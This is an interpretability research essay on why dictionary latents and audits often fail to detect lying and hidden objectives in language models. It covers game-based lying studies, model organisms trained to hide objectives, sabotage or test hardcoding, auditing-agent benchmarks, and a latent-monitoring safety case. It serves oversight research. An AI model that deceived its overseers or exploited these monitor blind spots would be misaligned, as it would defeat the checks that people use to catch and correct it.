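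Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in a third situation, where the researcher knows what she is looking for but has no data that isolates it. His example is a model that might be telling people either what it thinks is correct or what it thinks they believe is correct. When the two agree, the answers are the same, so labels based on those answers can't train a probe to tell the two mechanisms apart. Deception by the model itself often has this structure. A dictionary might contain a latent for one of the mechanisms, which a person could recognise from the text on which it fires. But if an auditor found no such latent, she would have no labelled cases for measuring how often her search misses one.

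## Deception-labelled latents that did not fire while models lied

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a game with secret roles to test latents with deception in their labels, and found that they mostly did not fire while a model lied. Lies are easy to identify in such a game because the rules give the model a role. If it tells the other players that it has a different one, nobody has to guess what it believes.

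### The game

The team adapted the party game Secret Hitler. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, then gives it a transcript of five finished rounds and part of a sixth. The model is the Fascist Leader, whose side wins at once if the players elect it president. It is now a candidate and must give a speech after two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and a new president can pardon offenders.

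The team tested 38 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen, and all of them lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, which makes this result hard to compare across models. A model that lies 10% of the time has about a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, but a 19% chance in 2 trials. Grok 3 had the lowest reported rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials, though a figure caption in the paper suggests that records of only 2 Grok trials survive. When the team replaced the political parties with snails and slugs, all six models they tried still lied at least once.

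Some of the lying was clearly strategic. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that claiming to be a Liberal was safest because nobody could check. But the instruction to win ruthlessly more or less encourages bluffing, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results are not evidence about spontaneous deception. The instruction also complicates the test of the latents, because a latent that accurately detects deception might not fire if the model represents its speech as ordinary play in a bluffing game.

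### What stayed inactive in Gemma 2

For Gemma 2, the team used a public dictionary with about 16,000 latents and searched its automatic labels for words like "deception" and "manipulation". They did this through Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Four of the latents they found stayed inactive during most of the lies:

- 14971, "deception and betrayal"
- 6442, "deception and manipulation"
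- 1741, "falsehoods in political speech"
- 10248, "misinformation in news contexts"

Only latent 5665, "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. That may not mean much, because every player in this game has a secret role, including the honest ones. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe the latents as "dormant" or reliably active but don't give firing rates for lies and honest speeches, so it's unclear whether latent 5665 responded differently to the two. They saw the same pattern when Gemma read some of the lies GPT-4 had told while playing a stock trader in an earlier study.

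An auditor who monitored the four latents could have truthfully written "no deception latent fired" about most of these speeches, and most readers would have concluded that the model was honest. But monitoring can miss a lie for several reasons. The dictionary may have no latent that tracks lying. It may have one whose label doesn't mention deception, so nobody monitors it. Or it may have a latent with a suitable label that doesn't fire when the model lies. The Gemma dictionary had suitably labelled latents, so the immediate failure was that they didn't fire, but it may also have contained a better latent under another name.

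Suppose a latent fires on 10% of lies and 1% of honest speeches, and half of all speeches are lies. If the latent doesn't fire on a speech, the probability that the speech is a lie falls from 50% to about 48%. If the latent instead fired on 95% of lies, its inactivity would lower the probability to about 5%.

### Measuring sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues had left the measurement of sensitivity to future work. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do it for thousands of latents:

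1. Search 2 million tokens of text for places where the latent fires, and collect 15 short examples.
2. Ask a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) to write ten new texts that resemble these examples.
3. Run the new texts through the model under study. The latent's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

The writer isn't shown the latent's label, because automatic labels are sometimes too general. A low score therefore means the latent doesn't fire on texts like its own examples. If the label also misdescribes those examples, an auditor who relies on it faces an additional error that the score doesn't measure.

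The method would underrate latents if the generated texts were poor imitations, so the team asked people to compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 at about 1 million. It also fell with width in all seven dictionary designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including the nested Matryoshka design. Absorption is one likely cause. Some latents with clear meanings still had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in one of the 1-million-latent dictionaries, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those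 fired on a fifth or fewer.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The team could only test latents that fired often enough to provide 15 examples, or about once in 133,000 tokens. It then dropped latents that stopped firing when it shortened their examples. The two filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. A latent for a rare kind of deception would probably not have been in the sample.

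Even a latent with a perfect score might not have fired on the lies in Secret Agenda. The examples for a latent labelled "deception and betrayal" are presumably passages about people betraying each other. The latent could fire on every new passage of that kind but not on the sentence "I am a Liberal", which is a lie only because of a role the model received more than a thousand words earlier.

Automatic labelling would also have trouble identifying any latent that tracked lies about an assigned role. For a dictionary trained on Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia shows examples from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. With such short extracts, a labeller might well call the latent "political speeches" or "declarations of loyalty".

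### Steering Llama 3.3 70B

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering, using a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and the snails-and-slugs version of the game. They adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and hidden agendas, on a scale from −1 (complete suppression) to +1 (maximum activation). The model, which was secretly the slug leader, kept claiming to be a snail even when the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either extreme. Steering did work on simpler concepts. For example, the team could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

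The team reports three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lying, but made the model badly incoherent. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", a latent that an auditor searching for labels about honesty would not have found, produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.

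Suppressing a latent has no effect if it wasn't firing. If the deception latents were as inactive in Llama as in Gemma, most of the failures to stop the lying were to be expected and add little to the earlier result.

The choice of dictionary may also have mattered. According to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire, which trained the dictionary, removed about 3.5% of its latents because they were harmful or dead, so a search of the public tool didn't cover everything the dictionary had learned. Goodfire also found that narrower, sparser dictionaries are better for steering, whereas classification probably benefits from wider ones, so one dictionary may be a poor choice for testing both. By February 2026 Goodfire had withdrawn the tool, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

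Some evidence suggests that Llama 3.3 70B can be steered towards honesty by other means. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes a direction computed as the difference between average activations on honest and deceptive answers. This direction distinguished deceptive answers that the model had chosen to give from honest ones with an AUC of 0.92. Steering with it pushed the model to tell the truth even when it was ordered in the prompt to keep lying. Glover is reporting his own work, and his scenarios differ from Secret Agenda. But if the result holds up, the steering failure is stronger evidence about the latents the team picked than about what the model represents.

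### The insider-trading test

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the latents' labels. They wrote 149 prompts based on the earlier stock-trader study, in which the model has a chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the replies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal. They then compared how strongly each latent fired for trades and refusals, using one dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for the 70-billion-parameter model. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters with both dictionaries.

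The team suggests that the latents capture something about ethical decision-making. The ones that differed most in the smaller model's dictionary point to a duller explanation. Their labels were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A reply that places an order contains quantities and trading code, and a refusal usually doesn't, so these latents would probably separate a perfectly legal trade from a refusal just as well. (These are automatic labels too, and could be wrong, but they fit the difference between the groups closely.)

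In the original study, the model made an illegal trade, which isn't itself a lie, and then lied by hiding the reason for the trade from its manager. A better test would compare the model's truthful and false reports of the same trade.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no budget for computing, tested few dictionaries, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. Their strongest result is therefore a set of counterexamples, which is enough to show that a plausible label doesn't make a latent a reliable detector of deception.

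### Separating the explanations

There are at least four possible reasons the latents did not fire while the models lied. Their labels may be wrong. The dictionary may be the wrong width, so that it lacks a suitable latent or splits that latent into several. The latents may respond to text about deception rather than to the act of deceiving. Or the model's lying may involve many latents, none of which stands out.

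To separate the effect of lying from the effect of the wording, a researcher needs to keep the words the same and change whether they are a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models, only one of which had a particular hidden goal. Both denied having it, so the same denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other. A probe that reads activations across many layers and tokens distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUC of 0.995.

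In Secret Agenda, the researcher could change the model's role to Liberal and have it give the same speech claiming to be a Liberal. A latent might still pass this test by detecting the role instead of the lie, so she would also need a Fascist Leader who admits the truth and a Liberal who falsely claims to be a Fascist. These four cases form the four-corner pattern described earlier, which means no single latent can pick out the lies if the layer stores role and claim only as two separate directions.

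With speeches for all four cases, some of them set aside for a final check, the explanations predict different results:

| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A latent with an unrelated label separates lies from honest speeches | Wrong label |
| No latent separates them in this dictionary, but one does in a narrower or wider one | Wrong width |
| The deception latents fire when a player accuses someone of lying, but not when the model lies | Latents for text about deception |
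| No single latent separates them at any width, but a probe that reads many latents does | A process spread over many latents |
| Only a probe that reads the full activations separates them | Information missing from the dictionary |

More than one explanation could be true at once. For example, the deception latents could respond only to talk about deception, while a latent with a misleading label tracks the lying.

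### A game in which some latents worked

Latents did track deception in another game. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of that name, in which two of the seven players are impostors who kill the others and try to avoid suspicion. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso picked the latents that differed most between answers given under instructions to be honest and answers given under instructions to be dishonest, rather than searching for labels. They then tested how well each latent distinguished impostors from ordinary players.

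The best latent, labelled "The assistant should promote and embody honesty", had an AUC of 0.967. "Acts of deception and dishonesty" scored 0.851. But "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for the honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to people analysing deception, which is plausible because ordinary players in this game spend the meetings working out who is lying.

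Four of the ten latents scored 0.500, the score a latent would get if it never fired. All four had labels about honesty or giving accurate information.

The successful latents may have detected the impostor role rather than deception, because the test compared players by role. Steering with these latents also failed, since small adjustments changed nothing and larger ones made the model hallucinate. Still, the result counts against any general claim that latents can't track lying. It also suggests that examples of the behaviour are a better guide than labels for choosing which latents to monitor.

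### Different kinds of lie

A latent or probe that works for one kind of lie may fail for another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other collections of lies. One set of probes used the activations of Gemma 2 27B at layer 31, and the other used latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 at the same layer. To estimate the best achievable score, they also trained a probe on half of each test collection and tested it on the other half. These probes used the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model's previous answer was deceptive.

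The table gives AUCs for logistic regression, with the score from activations first and the score from latents second.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
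| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that latents perform about as well as activations. The middle column only weakly supports this, because two methods that are both close to guessing will look similar whatever information they contain. The last column is better evidence, and suggests that the dictionary kept most of the information that separates these lies from honest answers, whereas the one in the DeepMind study of harmful intent seemed to lose some relevant information. But these probes could use all the latents together, so their success doesn't imply that any single latent tracks lying.

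The bottom row is the most worrying for an auditor because a probe trained on other lies usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, its AUC was as low as 0.13. The best training data for that model also depended on the type of lie being detected. Omissions worked best for denials of dangerous knowledge, while fabrications or exaggerations, depending on the layer, worked best for false identities. Training on all three kinds together never gave the best result.

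The study tested dictionary latents at only one layer and ran no significance tests. Even so, an auditor who measured a detector's sensitivity on fabrications would have little reason to assume the same sensitivity for a model that conceals information.

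## Searches for features known to be there

An auditor can learn how often her search misses a feature by running it on positive controls, which are cases where she knows the feature is present. The share of controls in which the search finds the feature is an estimate of the search's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a feature of a given kind if the model has it. The estimate applies to a real audit only as far as the features in the controls resemble the one she is looking for.

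### Planted features in artificial data

The simplest way to know which features are present is to generate artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. The team then trained dictionaries of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. Both settings match the way the data was generated, which no auditor of a real model could arrange.

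They scored the recovery of each true direction by its highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so a value above 0.8 is very unlikely to occur by chance. They ran the test once with equally common features and once with frequencies ranging from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real models.

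| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Missing most of the features cost them little, because rare features hardly affect a reconstruction score. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it occurs, and the frequencies here were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten. The most common 9% of features therefore account for a share of about

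$$1-10^{-0.09\times4.3}\approx0.59$$

A dictionary that captured only those features could explain about 59% of the variance, and rough approximations of the other features could account for the rest. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered almost none of them but still explained about 67%, so differences in frequency can't be the cause. The likely reason is that 3,200 directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, so many different combinations produce nearly the same activation. Even 20 directions picked at random capture about 20% of an activation's squared length on average, with the best possible weights. A dictionary that can pick a good set of 20 from 3,200 for each activation should capture much more, even if none of its directions is a true feature.

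In the version with unequal frequencies, an auditor who picked one of the 3,200 features at random and searched for a matching latent would wrongly report the feature absent more than 90% of the time with three of the designs, and 57% with TopK. She would be wrong more often for rare features. This agrees with the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, but here the missing features were certainly in the data.

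### How far the 9% depends on the set-up

Changing only the dictionary's design raised the recovery figure from under 10% to 43%, so the figure isn't an estimate for dictionaries in general. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the higher figure to TopK's hard limit on the number of active latents, which makes training less likely to find alternative solutions. But they doubt that the advantage carries over to real models, where TopK dictionaries did no better than the others on their checks.

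They also argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, since real features, unlike theirs, don't occur independently of one another. That isn't obvious, because unequal frequencies are more realistic than equal ones and raised recovery for three of the four designs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more elaborate test, generating data in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it, and TopK again performed best. The sparsity setting also mattered a good deal. Raising the number of active latents from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK.

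A dictionary's width also limits how many features it can learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains dictionaries with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 planted features, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096. If each latent can match only one feature, even perfect training would miss three quarters of the features. Korznikov and colleagues used a more favorable setup, with a latent for every feature.

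Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. If a design fails on data where every concept is a direction by construction, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where that may not be true. Passing is weaker evidence, because artificial data can show whether a training method finds directions that exist, but not whether a real model stores deception as a direction, how rare that direction would be, or whether anyone would recognise the latent from its label. The recovery score also doesn't measure when a latent fires, so a latent with the right direction would count as a success even if absorption kept it from firing in the cases that matter.

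### Random dictionaries that pass the usual tests

On a real model, researchers have to judge dictionaries by indirect measures, such as reconstruction and how easy the latents are to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on dictionaries whose training they had deliberately restricted. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder at random, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and direction.

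The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of the best single latent on tasks such as identifying a language, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
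| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 0.8 of random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within 0.95 of random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability barely changed either. A language model used automatic labels to predict which passages would activate a latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the dictionary whose directions had to stay within 0.8 of their starting points.

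Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature's direction lying within reach of that second dictionary is below 1 in $10^{315}$. The result is less surprising than this suggests, because a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can still turn 37 degrees towards it and reach a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for a decent score. The stricter version is better evidence. With a limit of 0.95, the same latent could reach a similarity of only about 0.31, but probing and editing scores fell only slightly.

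Training does have some benefit. Across several layers and models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. But the gaps are small enough that a dictionary with mostly random directions could explain about as much variance as a fully trained one and have similarly sensible labels. So even if a dictionary explains 85% of the variance and its latents have sensible labels, auditors can't infer that it would have had a latent for deception if the model represented deception.

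### A hidden objective in a trained model

Positive controls in real language models require a known flaw, so researchers train one in and call the result a model organism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built one at Anthropic and asked teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it. Its hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed preferences. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about these preferences and was then trained further to hide them. One of these beliefs was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate.

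Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour. Because they had both the weights and the data, the result can't show how much the SAEs contributed or whether the teams needed them. Four teams and one model are also far too few to estimate a detection rate.

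Unlike human auditors, who can't repeat the game once they know the answer, AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability and data search were both key to winning. Because they had also used this game while developing the agent, the rates may be higher than they would be on a new game.

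The agent's 13% success rate on a single attempt is discouraging for auditors, because the flaw was there and the agent had tools that could reveal it.

### Detection rates on AuditBench

One hidden objective can't show how detection varies between flaws, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two kinds of further training to make the model less likely to admit the behaviour, which gives four versions per behaviour.

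An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most added one other tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them described it.

| Extra tool | Runs in which a guess was right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
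| Raw text for the model to continue, in many varied versions | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, in many varied versions | 53.2% |
| Chosen openings for the model's replies, in many varied versions | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many varied inputs, and don't read the activations of the model being tested. Without the second model, they did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model.

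The one clear exception was a model with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a dictionary. The dictionary showed active latents for AI governance and regulation, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But with two of the tools in the table, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The SAE results are weaker evidence about dictionaries than they may seem. The tool ran 50 general-purpose prompts through the model and listed the most active latents at one layer. A behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user or topic might not show up on such prompts. Goodfire released the dictionary before these behaviours existed, so it would have no dedicated latent for a direction that the new training created. The agent also had to interpret the list. For a model that cheats on programming problems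 by hardcoding the expected test results, the list included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

A detection rate therefore measures the dictionary and the agent together. If a dictionary surfaces a relevant latent for 80% of flaws, and the agent draws the right conclusion in 40% of those cases, the search finds 32% of the flaws. An auditor who quotes only the 80% would overstate her search's sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues measured the first step separately, by asking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour, and found that tools that do well on this measure often fail to help the agent. A more capable agent might close some of the gap between what a tool surfaces and what the search finds.

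The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour. Every model in it has one, and the agent must offer ten guesses, so it can't report finding none. A smaller study comes closer to a real audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones, without revealing which was which. The auditor used about 2,100 test conversations per model, produced by an automated tester, and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

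The automated tester alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually spotted the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when summarising thousands of them, many with signs of more general misbehaviour. The audit examined behaviour rather than internals, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide. Three successes are also weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a method that catches only half of saboteurs would catch three out of three one time in eight.

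A positive control also needs to be checked for the flaw it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama, but that is a weaker test. When a search fails on a model that barely has the flaw, the cause may be the poor control rather than the search method.

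### Concepts that a base model only seemed to lack

Absence claims also arise when researchers compare two models. A chat model starts as a base model, trained only to continue text, and further training turns it into an assistant. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of both models at once. Each latent has one activation value and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a latent's direction for the base model is almost zero in length, the natural reading is that the chat model has a concept that the base model lacks.

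Earlier work had read crosscoders in this way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated it with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found 3,176 "chat-only" latents, whose base direction was at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Most of these turned out not to be specific to the chat model. The fault was in the training loss, which charges each active latent

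$$\lambda\,a_i\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

This causes two artefacts, the first of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and let $\lambda=0.5$ and $a_i=1$. Giving the latent a base direction of length 0.2 would remove a squared error of $0.2^2=0.04$ but add $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ to the penalty. No shorter length reduces the total loss either, so training sets the base direction to exactly zero. The concept then looks absent from the base model, although it is only weaker there.

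The second artefact is latent decoupling. If both models have a concept at strength 1, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. Separate chat-only and base-only latents add $\lambda$ each, for the same total, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. The crosscoder can then learn two latents for the same concept, each of which will look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, in which a chat-only and a base-only latent pointed in exactly the same direction.

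They exposed both artefacts with a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent $j$ and finds the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\ \sum\big\|\beta\,a_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}\big\|^2$$

The sum runs over a large sample of text. The same calculation for the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the base model relative to the chat model. In the example of complete shrinkage, the ratio is 0.2, although the crosscoder had not detected the concept in the base model.

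To tell the artefacts apart, the team split the base activations into the part the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed, and computed a ratio for each. After complete shrinkage, the concept should turn up in the missed part. After decoupling, it should turn up in the rebuilt part, because other latents supply it. Latents the crosscoder treated as shared served as positive controls, since the test should find them in both models. For the rebuilt part, many chat-only latents had ratios that overlapped with those of the shared latents. For the missed part, some had ratios as high as about 0.5. A latent counted as specific to the chat model if its ratio was below 0.5 for the rebuilt part and below 0.2 for the missed part, and most of the 3,176 chat-only latents did not meet both conditions.

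Changing the loss largely fixed the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their length, so the loss doesn't push weak directions to zero, and it discourages duplicate latents because each one counts toward the limit. Most of its chat-only latents passed. Its 3,176 best candidates included more genuine chat-only latents than the original 3,176 at every cutoff tested. One of its latents fires when the user states something false, and several concern refusals.

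A causal check supported the correction. The team added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidates that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other half.

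Passing the test doesn't prove that the base model lacks a concept. Latent scaling tests only the chat model's direction, so it could miss a concept that the base model stores along a different one. A linear probe trained on the base activations to predict when the latent fires would be a useful further check. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a latent is new or an existing one that has started to fire in new situations. But they showed that a penalty in the loss function caused many apparent absences, which they could show only by testing the latents against activations in which the concept might still be present.

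### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Training a flaw into a model may leave marks that a natural flaw would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this finding and accept that it may make their own models easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged more diffusely. *Diff Mining*, for example, compares a model's word probabilities before and after training. For the model with the 52 false beliefs, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the beliefs.

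Methods of this kind probably find planted flaws more easily, because they need a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared, and researchers who plant a flaw always have one. If a flaw developed gradually during a model's main training, there might be no copy that clearly predates it, and the difference between any two copies would include everything else the model had learned in between.

With dictionary searches, it is less clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. A dictionary trained before the flaw was planted may have no latent for it, whereas a dictionary trained on a model with a natural flaw had a chance to learn one. The AuditBench models were also trained not to admit their planted flaws, so a natural flaw might show up more readily in conversation.

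Comparing planting methods gives the best evidence that planting a behaviour affects how easily it is found. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents, and on 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations. Both types were given the same 14 behaviours. If the planting method can more than halve the detection rate, the rate for a flaw that nobody planted could be well above or below this range, and no experiment has yet shown which.

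Researchers could make the controls more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that an obvious signature in the activations unfairly favours methods that read them, and proposes two checks. A classifier should do no better than 50% at telling the altered model's reasoning from the original's, and the differences between the two models' activations should not point to the planted behaviour. A model that passes both checks is a fairer test, but the checks compare it only with the original model, not with one that developed the flaw naturally.

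For now, a failed control is more informative than a successful one. If a search misses a flaw that a model demonstrably has, its failure to find flaws in another model is weak evidence that there are none. A search that finds the known flaw could still be much less sensitive to natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many types of model, since nobody knows which type best matches the difficulty of auditing future systems. Until somebody does, the detection rate on the hardest type seems a safer guide than the average.

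## How a safety case and system cards word negative findings

Knowing how often a search misses things helps only if the audit's published conclusion reflects it. Safety cases and system cards show how developers word such conclusions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and risks. In 2024 Anthropic published a post sketching three possible safety cases, one of which relies on interpretability. Several of the company's system cards since 2025 also describe searches of a model's internals.

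### A claim about reasoning instead of features

The sketch concerns an imagined model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, sabotage their work, behave well only during tests, or undermine the systems that oversee it. They train SAEs on every layer and monitor certain latents (called features in the post) while the model runs. All the evidence is hypothetical and deliberately optimistic, and by the post's own account, none of its three sketches fully deals with sabotage.

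The developers in the sketch don't claim that the model lacks a feature for malicious planning, and they decline to assume that features are real. They claim that reasoning of high concern doesn't happen through processes that leave the monitored latents inactive. If $M$ is the set of monitored latents, the claim is

$$\text{reasoning of high concern}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{at least one latent in } M \text{ fires}$$

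If this holds and every latent in $M$ is inactive, no such reasoning is taking place. The developers can therefore infer functional absence without first establishing dictionary or representational absence. They need $M$ as a whole to be sensitive, but the individual latents could be arbitrary units as long as they fire at the right times. A realist and a perspectivist could therefore both accept the claim.

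Elsewhere the developers say more cautiously that they will probably detect concerning reasoning if it occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome. Repetition makes detection more likely if the misses are independent. Suppose an act of sabotage takes ten steps and the monitored latents catch the reasoning at each step with a probability of 0.3. The chance of missing all ten is $0.7^{10}\approx0.03$. But absorption could make a latent miss the same kind of reasoning every time, and in the extreme case the chance of missing the whole plan stays at 0.7.

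### Choosing the monitored latents

The developers choose and test $M$ as follows:

1. They list human concepts relevant to sabotage, including deception, secret agendas, social reasoning and malign plans.
2. A weaker model labels every latent, and they keep the ones whose labels match a listed concept. They use a weaker model because it shows no sign of being able to sabotage the labelling.
3. They look for latents that fire when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
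4. They inspect the candidates by hand and sort them into moderate concern, such as deception, and high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan.
5. They test the latents on three model organisms. Some latents of concern must fire in every instance of misbehaviour and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour.
6. They estimate how much data an SAE needs to learn the rarest features that matter, and train on at least that much.
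7. They play a game in which a red team builds misaligned models and a blue team tries to catch them with the whole procedure. The red team knows the procedure but not which latents are in $M$, and must explain how each flaw could plausibly arise from training.

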